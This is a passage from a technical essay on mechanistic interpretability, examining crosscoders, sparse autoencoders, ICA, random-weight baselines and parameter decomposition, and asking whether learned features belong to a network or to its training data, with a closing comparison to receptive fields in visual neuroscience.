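The proposed remedy is a BatchTopK crosscoder, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. Without the penalty, small base directions no longer shrink to zero. Training also favors a shared latent over a decoupled pair, because the pair takes up two of the limited places instead of one.

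To test whether a latent is really chat-only, one can take its contribution to the chat model's reconstruction, fⱼ(x)dⱼ_chat, and find the multiple β of it that best fits each model's activations. The base model's β divided by the chat model's should be near 0 if the concept is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models share it equally. Fitting β separately to the base model's reconstruction and its error distinguishes decoupling, where other latents represent the concept in the base model, from shrinkage, where training has wrongly pushed the latent's base decoder vector toward zero.

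On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed this check. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed. Minder and colleagues then added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 latents with the highest ω and split them in half by ω. The higher half closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions on the first few tokens of a response, compared with 6 percent for the lower half. In the original crosscoder, ω did not identify the latents that closed more of the gap.

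The surviving latents often have clear meanings. One activated at 57.1 on a question asking when the model was scared, and at 15.7 on the same question about people. About 40 percent of the chat-only latents activated mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Base models are trained little on these tokens, so the two models may differ most on inputs that only the chat model has learned to use.

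### How a more frequent feature can look new

A feature may be too rare to get a latent in the base model's dictionary. Fine-tuning can make it common enough to get one in the tuned model's dictionary, even if the feature's direction doesn't change.

Crosscoders have a related problem because each latent has only one activation for both models. Suppose a feature has the same direction and strength in both, but the base model activates it on only a share q of the tokens where the chat model does. If a latent follows the chat model's use, its base direction should have the length n that minimises

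q(1 − n)² + (1 − q)n²,

which is n = q. The relative norm is then 1 − q/2. If fine-tuning makes the feature ten times as frequent and keeps its old uses, q is 0.1 and ω is 0.95, so the feature counts as chat-only. A fivefold increase is enough to reach the threshold of 0.9.

Neither BatchTopK nor the β check removes this ambiguity. In the example, the ratio of the two β values is also q, provided no other features interfere, so the latent would pass the check as specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their crosscoder whether a latent is new or an old one with a different activation pattern.

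Simulations support this explanation. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues gave two artificial models the same features but varied how often each feature was active in both at once. When a feature was rarely active in both at once, the crosscoder represented it as exclusive to one model or the other. This may explain why comparisons of real models at Anthropic found similar numbers of exclusive latents in both models, often with similar meanings.

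Latents exclusive to one model also tend to be active more often and to mix several concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary, since a shared latent reduces the error in two models and an exclusive one in only one. Later designs reserve latents for differences between the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary in advance into shared latents and those exclusive to each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding latents relevant to the trained behaviour in all 10 narrowly tuned models it tested, whereas BatchTopK crosscoders did so in only some. These designs make differences easier to find, but a reserved latent can still represent a feature that existed before fine-tuning and now appears in a new context.

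### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some fine-tuning changes activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its untuned version on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions. This compares M with S, because the text is unrelated to the tuning.

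When they translated these average differences into words, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the tuning topic. Adding the differences back to the tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with ten times as many questions.

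The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. Replacing the tuned model's activation with the base model's, along the direction of the average difference between the two, made predictions worse on the tuning data. On ordinary text, the replacement improved predictions in two of three models, and the result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear. Adding one ordinary text for every ten tuning texts greatly weakened the traces, and broad chat tuning left few or none.

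Comparing fitted directions would not reveal a constant shift of this kind, because ICA removes it by centring the data and an SAE can absorb it in its bias. The shift also may not involve a new direction, since the base model presumably already had features for cats and cakes. If those features were active on unrelated text, that would be an extreme case of drift.

### Learning to use images

Training on images is more likely to change the directions, because the language model receives a kind of input it has never processed. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-More, a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned to answer questions about images. They continued training Llama's public SAEs on LLaVA-More's activations and compared each latent's direction before and after.

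After fine-tuning, SAEs adapted to text tokens stayed closely aligned with the original dictionary in every layer, while SAEs adapted to image tokens rotated strongly away from it in the early layers and aligned with it only in later ones. Both used the same fine-tuned model, so the change in weights cannot by itself explain the difference. The image SAEs also had more opportunity to diverge from the original dictionary, because they trained on 28.4 million tokens and the text SAEs on only 3.2 million.

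Naghashyar and colleagues classified about 5 percent of latents as adapted. To count as adapted, a latent had to respond to visual input and be among the quarter whose directions had turned most. There is always such a quarter, however little the latents turn, so the 5 percent does not measure how much of the dictionary changed.

Some of the adapted directions affect what the model computes. Removing one of the six directions most important for spatial relations reduced accuracy on questions about the corresponding relation by 8 to 16 percentage points, but reduced accuracy on general questions by less than 1 point. Removing random latents from the same layer had little effect. To show that rotating a latent's direction during fine-tuning mattered, one would also have to remove its original direction and find a smaller effect.

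### How to show that a direction moved

Fitting both models on the same text removes the most obvious confound, but a few others remain. The whole coordinate frame may have rotated, as Bricken and colleagues warn and as happened between the independently trained copies of Pythia. Such a rotation doesn't change the angles between features, so it cannot explain why a feature has turned relative to the others. Refits with different seeds and a control model trained further on ordinary text, like the one Gupte and colleagues used, would show how much we should expect features to turn without the fine-tuning of interest.

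As in the tests of context, the feature also needs an independent definition, such as pairs of inputs that differ only in whether they mention harm. Even then, the difference between the average activations can change direction while every column of A stays fixed. Suppose the base model represents harm along a₁, and fine-tuning teaches it to activate an existing refusal feature along a₂ whenever harm appears. The measured direction then changes from a₁ to a₁ + a₂.

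Inputs that mention harm but give the model nothing to refuse, such as news reports about crimes, can settle this. If the harm direction in the tuned model is still a₁ on these reports, it only appeared to turn because harm and refusal occurred together. If it has turned there too, removing only the component of the new direction that is perpendicular to a₁ can test whether that component affects how the model handles harm. The same removal in the base model should have little effect.

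## Structure in the data that the network does not use

Even a direction that recurs in every refit may reveal little about the network. ICA and SAEs use only activations, which are a function of the inputs. Regularities in the inputs can therefore produce sparse, heavy-tailed directions in a layer even if no later layer uses them.

A layer's activations may contain structure that the network does not use, so we need to distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations help to describe a layer's activations in as few bits as possible. Features of the model are the quantities that the network computes with. One way to define these precisely is as the features that give the whole network the simplest causal graph, with the fewest connections between layers. The two sets may coincide, but ICA and SAEs optimize only for features of the activations.

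### A circle and four coloured shapes

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and computes x + 2y. In the data, (x, y) always lies on a circle of radius 1, but the network does not use this and would compute x + 2y for any other pair.

An SAE with eight latents, one active at a time, can place its directions 45 degrees apart, so that each latent covers one arc of the circle. This leaves only 5 percent of the squared length unexplained. If the points cluster in eight places, every refit should return the same eight directions. These directions describe the data well, but the network does not divide its inputs into eight groups. If the points filled a square instead, ICA would return the x and y axes, although the network would be the same.

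Real text has far more regularities than a network of limited size can learn to use. Many of the unused ones may still be present in its activations.

The second example concerns structure that the network does use, but in different units. Let an activation be

h = r v₁ + q v₂,

where r is +1 for red and −1 for blue, q is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Later layers read colour and shape separately. If all four combinations are equally common, these are the points (±1, ±1) of the four-point example. As before, ICA recovers colour and shape, but an SAE with four latents prefers one latent for each combination, such as red squares, because it then needs one active latent instead of two. How later layers read the activation plays no part in this comparison.

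ICA separates colour from shape here only because the two are independent in the data. If every square were red and every circle blue, ICA would merge colour and shape, as happens with the features for French and legal text, regardless of how the later layers used them.

The SAE's tendency to learn combinations also has limits. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would need 100 latents for the combinations but only 20 for the separate properties, so an SAE with a small dictionary might represent colour and shape separately. If the strengths of colour and shape also varied independently, one active latent could no longer reconstruct every activation exactly. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues relies on this kind of variation.

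It is also debatable whether a latent for red squares is a failure. One can argue that a dictionary is meant to translate the network's activations into human concepts, and that "red square" is a correct translation at another level of description. An analyst can still recover the separate role of colour by tracing the latents' effects. A later layer that reads colour along v₁ gets the same value from v₁ + v₂ (red square) as from v₁ − v₂ (red circle), so the two latents have the same effect on anything that depends only on colour.

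The counterargument is that this defence would also justify using the network's original coordinates, since every feature is some combination of them. A decomposition was supposed to show which combinations the later layers use. The defence still seems fair for colour and shape, because people can understand the four latents and the network does represent both properties. It is weaker for the circle, because the eight arcs don't correspond to anything the network computes.

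### SAEs on networks with random weights

A network that has learned nothing provides a test of how much structure comes from the data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared five versions:

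- the trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- a control in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for each token, so that even repeated words have nothing in common.

A language model labelled 100 latents per SAE. Given each label and some text with marked tokens, it then judged whether the marks showed where the latent was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million for two of the models, and the results were similar.

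Part of the explanation may be that random weights preserve the structure of their inputs. Suppose the input vectors have the form B s, with independent sources s, and an untrained layer multiplies them by a random invertible matrix R. Then

h = R B s,

which is the ICA model with mixing matrix A = R B. The sources and their kurtosis are unchanged, so ICA recovers them as well as it would from the inputs. A nonlinear layer can even add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian vectors through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the output from sparser codes than the input. They leave open whether preserving or adding sparsity matters more in a random transformer.

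In text, the simplest recurring source of such structure is the token itself. An untrained network could give each token a random unit vector in 768 dimensions. If one token makes up a thousandth of the text, the projection onto its vector is 1 for that token and close to zero for the others, with a variance of about 1/768. The excess kurtosis of these projections is nearly 190. Liu and Han's GPT-2 component for the word "after" had a kurtosis of 298, so a component can have a kurtosis of this order and a clear label without reflecting anything the network has learned. Their video-game component is harder to explain this way because it responds to a topic rather than a single word.

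Latents from random networks were simpler than those from trained networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. A latent in the middle of an untrained Pythia-6.9B responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes or people. Some latents in a trained model were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average label score is not enough evidence that SAEs find something learned in trained networks, rather than that SAEs find nothing learned there.

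Agreement between seeds separates the two cases better. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights. They no longer found the large set of stable latents they had seen in the trained model, although automatic labels for the random model could still score highly. Recurrence across seeds is therefore some evidence that training has shaped the activations. It does not show that later layers use a direction, since bunched points on the circle would also give recurring directions.

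### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Another baseline keeps the trained network and makes part of the dictionary random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents. The researchers fixed either the latents' directions or the encoder's weights at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the directions could change during training, but their cosine similarity with their random starting points had to stay at or above 0.8.

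In the table, probing accuracy is how well a single latent can classify a property of a text, such as its language. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. The explained variance comes from SAEs with a learned threshold for each latent, and the other scores come from BatchTopK SAEs.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
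|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | — | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The milder version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. These latents can therefore learn a great deal, so their good scores are weak evidence against SAEs. The fully fixed directions, a stricter baseline, match the trained SAE on probing but do clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a judgment of SAEs.

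A random dictionary can also reproduce a result about fine-tuning. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares the shift that supervised fine-tuning causes in graphs built from SAE latents with the differences between training seeds. The shift was 15.9 standard deviations from the seed average with a trained SAE and 16.4 with random directions. Fine-tuning had changed the activations enough to be detected with arbitrary directions, so the detection was not evidence for the trained latents in particular. This control used only one random dictionary.

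### Testing directions by removing them

Ablation, which means removing a direction from the activations and measuring how the output changes, can reveal directions that the network ignores. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only the one combination of their activations that gives x². The activations also vary in other directions, but removing any direction perpendicular to this combination leaves the output unchanged.

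A direction can pass an ablation test without being one of the network's own units. On the circle, the latent at 45 degrees reconstructs the point (0.71, 0.71), where the network's output is 2.12. Removing this latent reduces the output to 0, so the latent passes the test, even though the network has no unit for that arc. A latent for red squares would pass too. Testing whether the network relies on the circle requires points off the circle, which the data do not contain.

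The result of an ablation also depends on the inputs. Removing a direction for indentation may have a large effect on Python code and none on court rulings. A poor measure can add to the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found this in two common SAE benchmarks, which remove latents and record the effect on separately trained classifiers. When the top 500 latents were removed, scores fell as the SAEs trained, as though an untrained SAE were better. Lim and colleagues' repaired transcoders did score better on an ablation test that measured the network's own output, but the repair used the new data's correlations.

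### Dictionaries trained on later effects

Instead of testing directions afterwards, one can include their effects in the training objective. An end-to-end SAE replaces the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ, runs the remaining layers and compares the predictions. A simple version minimises

E_D( KL( p(h), p(ĥ) ) + α‖c‖₁ ),

where p(h) is the network's distribution over next tokens and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are equal. For a small error e = h − ĥ, the divergence is approximately ½ eᵀG e. The matrix G measures how strongly each direction affects the prediction, so it depends on the later weights as well as on the input. In the x² example, errors in the unused directions cost nothing, and the SAE has no reason to spend latents on them.

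The objective is still an average over D. If feature i has direction aᵢ, strength zᵢ and frequency pᵢ, leaving it out costs about

½ pᵢ · E_D( zᵢ² aᵢᵀG aᵢ | feature i is active ),

if we ignore its interactions with other errors. Compared with a standard SAE, the feature's effect on the output now matters, but so does its frequency. A dictionary of limited size can therefore keep different features for court rulings and for code. Nor does the change settle the colour-and-shape case. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation exactly and so give the same predictions, and the sparsity penalty still favours the combinations.

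Transcoders map a feedforward layer's input to its output, but they too learn this mapping only on D. Suppose a layer computes x² + y² and every input in D lies on the unit circle, so the layer's output is always 1. A transcoder can match the layer exactly on D by outputting a constant with no active latents, but it will be wrong for any input off the circle.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

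A more radical remedy is to decompose the weights, which do not change with the input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition and lists earlier work that used singular value decomposition. Singular value decomposition needs no data, but the directions it finds must be perpendicular. If several singular values are equal, it also determines their directions only up to a rotation, as whitening does.

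Attribution-based parameter decomposition looks for components that add up to the network's weights, with only a few of them used on any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the method as estimating how much each component contributes to the output and keeping the highest-ranked ones across a batch of examples. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed a version that needs less computation and is less sensitive to its settings.

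The latest version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where each part reads the activation along v_c and writes its result along u_c, and Δ is a small remainder. A second network estimates the importance g_c of each part at each token, between 0 and 1. If g_c is 0, it should be possible to remove the part, fully or partly, without changing the output. Training penalises changes in the output when unimportant parts are weakened, both at random and in the combinations that an adversary finds most damaging. It also penalises the average of Σ_c g_c^p over a batch, for a constant p > 0, so that few parts are important at once.

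Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and on average 205 of them were important at each token. On a prompt with an open angle bracket, removing two parts lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.046. The method used fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same loss when each used its standard objective. This advantage disappeared when both used the same objective, though the transcoders did worse on objectives other than the one used to train them.

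Requiring the parts to add up to the network's actual weights removes some artefacts of the data. In the circle example, the weights (1, 2) are already a single part. Splitting them into eight parts, one for each arc, would fail because an input at 45 degrees has a nonzero value along several of the other arcs' directions, so removing those arcs' parts would change the output.

The adversarial test also rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables of the data. Such a decomposition has a separate component for every training example, chosen to reproduce the output on that example alone. It gives perfect results when only the matching component is used, but fails when other components stay partly on and interfere. The published decomposition only partly passes this test. Its divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320.

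The choice between valid decompositions can still depend on D. Let a layer read colour along v₁ and shape along v₂, with

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ.

The same matrix can be written as

W = ½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ.

Both versions add up to W exactly, and the number of parts needed per input depends on the data:

| Data | Colour and shape parts | Mixed parts |
|---|---|---|
| Every object has a colour and a shape: (±1, ±1) | 2 | 1 |
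| Each input has only one of them: (±√2, 0), (0, ±√2) | 1 | 2 |

For a red square, the second mixed part gives zero, because (v₁ − v₂)ᵀ(v₁ + v₂) = 0. Removing any fraction of it therefore leaves the output unchanged, even if an adversary chooses the fraction. As a result, the penalty on importance selects the mixed parts on the first data set and the colour and shape parts on the second, although W is the same in both. If u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular and equally long, singular value decomposition does not distinguish between the two versions, so the choice depends on the data.

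The method also penalizes each part according to how often it is important. If the importances are all 0 or 1, the penalty for a part that is important at n positions in a batch is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). Suppose two computations each occur at 100 positions, with no overlap. The total penalty is 1,332 units if each computation has its own part and 1,530 if one part handles both. This encourages parts with a single role, but it also makes the result depend on how often each computation occurs in the data.

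Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, a related method, reconstructs gradients for individual examples instead of the weights. It also gets its information about the network from a sample of inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a narrow subset of the data to recover only the relevant parts with less computation. This would work if changing the data only selected different parts from a fixed set, but in the colour-and-shape example it replaces the parts themselves. Decomposing one language model separately on court rulings and on Python code would show which happens in practice, with repeated runs on each corpus as a baseline.

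## Whether features belong to the network or to the network and its data

Suppose someone fits one dictionary to a language model's activations on court rulings and another to its activations on Python code, and 60 percent of the directions match. Researchers could accept this measurement but disagree about whether the other 40 percent are features of the network, because they define "feature" differently.

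### A definition relative to a class of inputs

Let 𝒟 be a class of input distributions, such as all large collections of English prose. We can say that a feature belongs to the network relative to 𝒟 if refitting on every distribution in 𝒟 recovers it. That is, with the network f and the method fixed, the dictionary F(f, D, method) contains a close match for the feature's direction for every D in 𝒟.

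We can then ask how large the class of corpora can become before a feature drops out. If the class contains only one corpus, every direction that the fit reliably returns counts as the network's own, and adding corpora can only shorten the list. In the earlier example with six features, dictionaries with three latents each share only the bracket and number features. With five latents each, they also share the features for legal citations and quoted text. They don't share the features for Latin phrases and loop variables at any size, because each is inactive on one of the two corpora.

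No feature belongs to the network relative to all possible distributions, because every feature is inactive on some of them. One could exclude the corpora on which a feature is inactive, but one would then need a way to tell when the feature is present without relying on the fit. Pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect can provide this, but only for features that someone has already thought of.

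If two sources are independent in court rulings and also in code, they are usually dependent in the pooled text. When a legal source is strong, the token probably comes from a ruling, so a code source is less likely to be strong. The pool then violates a condition of the invariance theorem that each corpus satisfies. A search that maximises total kurtosis still finds the columns of the mixing matrix in the pool if the matrix is the same in both corpora and all sources have mean zero and positive excess kurtosis in each. In the four-point example, however, the pair of axes that ICA returns depends on which corpus supplies more of the data, so neither pair belongs to the network alone relative to the class of all such mixtures.

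Requiring a match on every member is also too strict when the method is noisy. If a fit misses a feature 5 percent of the time because of its random seed, the feature has only a 36 percent chance of appearing in all 20 refits. A workable version of the definition would require a feature to recur across corpora about as often as it does across seeds on one corpus.

A feature can also recur because of structure in the text that the network does not use. For example, some of the latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks respond to single tokens. To count as part of the network's computation, a feature must therefore also pass a causal test.

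### One set of features, with data as a lens

Apollo Research's forum post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. On a natural reading, the weights implement one algorithm, and the inputs only determine what it runs on. Similarly, a calculator adds in the same way whatever sums people type into it, so we would say that addition belongs to the calculator alone.

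The discussion under *activation space interpretability may be doomed* includes a case where this works. Suppose the later layers read an activation h only through y = ⟨w, h⟩ and compute g(y) from it. The gradient of the output, which gives the direction in which a small change to h has the most effect, is

g′(y) w.

The gradient lies along w for every input where g′(y) is not zero. Uncentred principal component analysis of the gradients therefore returns w for any D that contains such inputs, even if the activations vary most in other directions.

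With two read-outs, w₁ and w₂, the gradient becomes g₁′(y₁)w₁ + g₂′(y₂)w₂. The gradients from varied data still span the plane containing w₁ and w₂. But the principal axes within that plane depend on the choice of data, because they depend on how the multipliers g₁′(y₁) and g₂′(y₂) vary together across D. One could look for sparse directions in the gradients instead, but participants in the discussion report that training for sparse attributions was brittle and hard to tune.

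More fundamentally, the simplest account of a computation can depend on the range of inputs. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(y + 2) always outputs y + 2 if y stays between −1 and 1 on D. A layer of such neurons is then linear apart from a constant, so no basis is special. On inputs where y falls below −2, the neuron outputs 0 instead, and this nonlinearity distinguishes the neuron's axis from other directions.

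A defender of this view can answer that the network would behave this way on those inputs whether or not anyone supplies them. That seems right, but then the network's features depend on how it behaves on inputs outside D, and the defender has to say which of those inputs count.

### One set of features, from which the data select

The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues also assumes one fixed list of features, but the data play a larger role in it because, under the recovery principle, a dictionary of limited size keeps the features that are frequent in its training data. They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. A person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then struggle to describe a tree standing alone. The need to describe other scenes favours separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". They think a similar pressure explains why nearly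 all human languages have words for concepts such as "river" and "knee".

In Peng and colleagues' embedding experiments, one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 behaved like "sidewalktree", responding to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. A dictionary with 131,072 latents had separate latents for these. The directions that detect words beginning with particular letters also became less similar. Their median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072, as one would expect if the smaller dictionary's directions still shared a common component. However, Peng and colleagues use the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for the true features, so the comparison shows how a larger dictionary separates mixtures found in a smaller one, but not that the larger one contains no mixtures.

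Another of their results makes it less clear that the features belong to a network at all. They correlated the activations of latents from the largest Gemini and Nemotron embedding model dictionaries on the same texts. About 11,000 latents had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, including latents for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. They suggest that different models may draw on a common set of features. If so, these features belong to what the texts describe at least as much as to either network. Regularities in the texts could also produce matches even if neither network uses those regularities. Repeating the comparison with a randomly initialised embedding model would show how many of the 11,000 matches depend on training.

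SAEs can miss features for reasons other than frequency. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyses an SAE whose encoder is a single matrix followed by a simple nonlinear function. It proves that this SAE fully recovers the true features in the limit where almost every input has at most one active feature, provided that the dictionary is large enough and no two feature directions have a positive scalar product. When several features are active together, some can shrink or vanish in the SAE's output.

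The two results are compatible because Peng and colleagues' theorem allows several features to be active at once but also allows the encoder to be any function, however complex. Ordinary SAEs have simple encoders, so a latent may be missing on one corpus because of how features overlap there, even if its feature is frequent.

### A relation between network and data

A commenter on Apollo Research's post argues that weights alone cannot show whether a model is safe. Someone who knows everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B still cannot judge its safety without knowing what A and B are. The same weights could be safe on one distribution of problems and unsafe on another. For example, a network that detects dark spots might sort fruit well but misdiagnose skin lesions.

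The argument is convincing about safety and about labels such as "bruise" or "tumour". It does not show that the directions depend on the data, because the network may use the same direction in both cases. The ReLU example supports that stronger claim better, because the basis that matters in that example changes with the range of inputs.

The same comment points out that a network needs to keep only the information that helps with its task on its training data. If the network lacks a concept, its weights and activations may not show that the concept is missing. An analyst can notice this only by comparing the network with the problems it will face.

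Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, developed a way to measure how parts of a network respond to a change of data. They start from the trained weights w* and consider random weights w nearby, with probability proportional to

exp( −nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ),

where L is the average loss on the original data. Weights that predict badly or lie far from w* are therefore unlikely, and the constants n, β and γ determine how unlikely. For a component C, such as one attention head, let φ_C be the increase in loss when only that component's weights differ from w*. Now replace a share h of the data with text from another distribution D′. The susceptibility of the component is

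χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩/dh at h = 0,

where ⟨φ_C⟩ is the average of φ_C over the nearby weights. Changing h changes the loss inside the exponential, and differentiating gives

χ = −Cov( φ_C, L′ − L ),

where L′ is the loss on D′. The covariance uses only weights sampled with the original data, so nobody has to retrain the network on each mixture. Replacing L′ with the loss on one token gives a susceptibility for that token. After subtracting each head's average, a negative value means that changes to the head that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss. The head therefore seems to help predict the token. A positive value suggests that it works against the token.

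Baker and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers, trained on part of the Pile. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections, computed a susceptibility for every token and head, and applied principal component analysis to each layer.

| Component | Variance in the first layer | Variance in the second layer | Interpretation |
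|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word boundaries, with a similar response from all heads |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Repeated sequences, with the induction circuit opposed to the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, less clearly |

The second component is the most informative because it picks out an induction circuit that earlier work had identified by other means. It separated this circuit from the other heads in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. How a network responds to a change in data can thus reveal real parts of the network, even when they account for little of the variance.

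*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens in context by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters. Some concern general features of language, such as prepositions, and others conventions of particular sources, such as HTML tags or Python syntax. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90 percent of the members.

These measurements do not show whether an SAE's directions depend on D. The architecture defines the heads, so the method does not have to find a basis. It also measures how changing the data would affect which nearby weights fit well, whereas refitting an SAE leaves the network's weights unchanged. But one could define a similar quantity for an SAE by measuring how far a fitted direction turns when a small share of new text is added to the corpus.

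In the earlier example, the two columns are at 0 and 53.1 degrees. When all the data come from a corpus with source variances 4 and 1, the leading principal component is at 7.2 degrees. If 10 percent of the data come instead from a corpus with variances 1 and 4, the component turns to 10.3 degrees, while the columns stay in place. The effect of a small change in the data does not always predict the effect of a large one, however, since the ICA axes in the four-point example jump suddenly.

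### More than one basis at once

There may also be no single correct dictionary, even for one network and one corpus. Suppose a network represents 1,000 cities in a 50-dimensional subspace whose axes stand for properties such as size or closeness to the sea. The vector for Lisbon is then a sum of property vectors. One part of the network uses the Lisbon direction to recall facts about the city, and another uses the closeness-to-sea direction to predict words about boats.

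Both directions carry quantities that the network uses, but they cannot belong to one dictionary with those quantities as its activations. If fᵢ are the city directions and eⱼ the property directions, the activation can be written in two ways:

h = Σᵢ cᵢ fᵢ = Σⱼ c′ⱼ eⱼ.

If one dictionary contains both sums, they add up to 2h instead of h. Halving all the coefficients would fix the total, but the part of the network that reads Lisbon would then appear to depend on both the city latents and all the property latents. The part that reads closeness to the sea may need connections to all 1,000 city latents if there are no property latents, and the part that reads Lisbon needs connections to up to 50 property latents if there are no city latents.

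In such a network, dictionaries trained on two corpora could learn different directions without either being wrong. Text that mentions one city at a time favours city latents, because one latent can then represent many properties. Text that describes unnamed places, each by a few properties, favours property latents. A low rate of shared features would therefore be weak evidence that one of the dictionaries had failed.

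One objection is that a city in this example is only a bundle of properties. Lisbon with a completely different set of properties would be another city, so the properties seem more fundamental, and they are the better units for describing the space. But a list of properties alone would make it hard to recognise the part of the network that stores facts about Lisbon, just as a list of neuron activations makes it hard to recognise features. The directions that matter depend on what reads them, and different parts of a network need not read in the same basis.

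A network may have some knowledge that no direction represents. A route planner that compares thousands of routes may reliably avoid a congested bridge even though no variable in it stands for "avoid the bridge". Conversely, a variable such as an internal counter may matter to a computation but match no recognisable property of the text, so researchers could not label it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Both possibilities are reasons to doubt that a list of labelled directions, however long, would describe everything a network does, but they do not cast doubt on well-tested directions such as the one for refusal.

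### Receptive fields in the visual system

Neuroscientists have long had a similar problem with cells in the eye and the visual cortex. A cell's linear receptive field is a set of weights on the points of an image, and the weighted sum predicts how strongly the cell fires. Researchers estimate the weights by showing the cell many images and relating them to its response. The estimated weights depend on whether the images are natural or artificial, such as random noise.

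In *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells*, Almasi, Meffin and colleagues (2020) recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex of cats while showing the cats white noise and natural scenes with the same overall contrast. They fitted a model in which a cell can have several linear filters, each followed by a nonlinear function. Natural scenes revealed about twice as many filters as noise did. The cells also fired more during natural scenes, but this did not explain the difference in the number of filters. The researchers attribute that difference to particular patterns that reach much higher contrast in natural scenes. The filters that noise did not reveal are much like a neural network's features that hardly vary on a corpus.

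The shape of the filters can change too. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* compared models of marmoset retinal cells whose filters were fitted to either white noise or natural movies. For each type of stimulus, the models fitted to it predicted the cells' responses more accurately than those fitted to the other. Receptive fields were larger under natural movies in one cell type but did not change significantly in size in two others. The study concludes that the cells' spatial processing adapts to the statistics of the stimulus.

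A linear model can produce such differences even if the cell does not adapt. Let x₁ and x₂ be the contrast in two parts of an image, independent and with mean zero, and let a cell's response relative to its resting rate be

r = x₁ + x₁²x₂.

The best linear weights are E(x₁r)/E(x₁²) = 1 for the first part and E(x₂r)/E(x₂²) = E(x₁²) for the second. The second weight therefore equals the variance of x₁, which is a property of the images:

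| Variance of x₁ | Fitted weights | Direction of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 and 0.25 | 14° |
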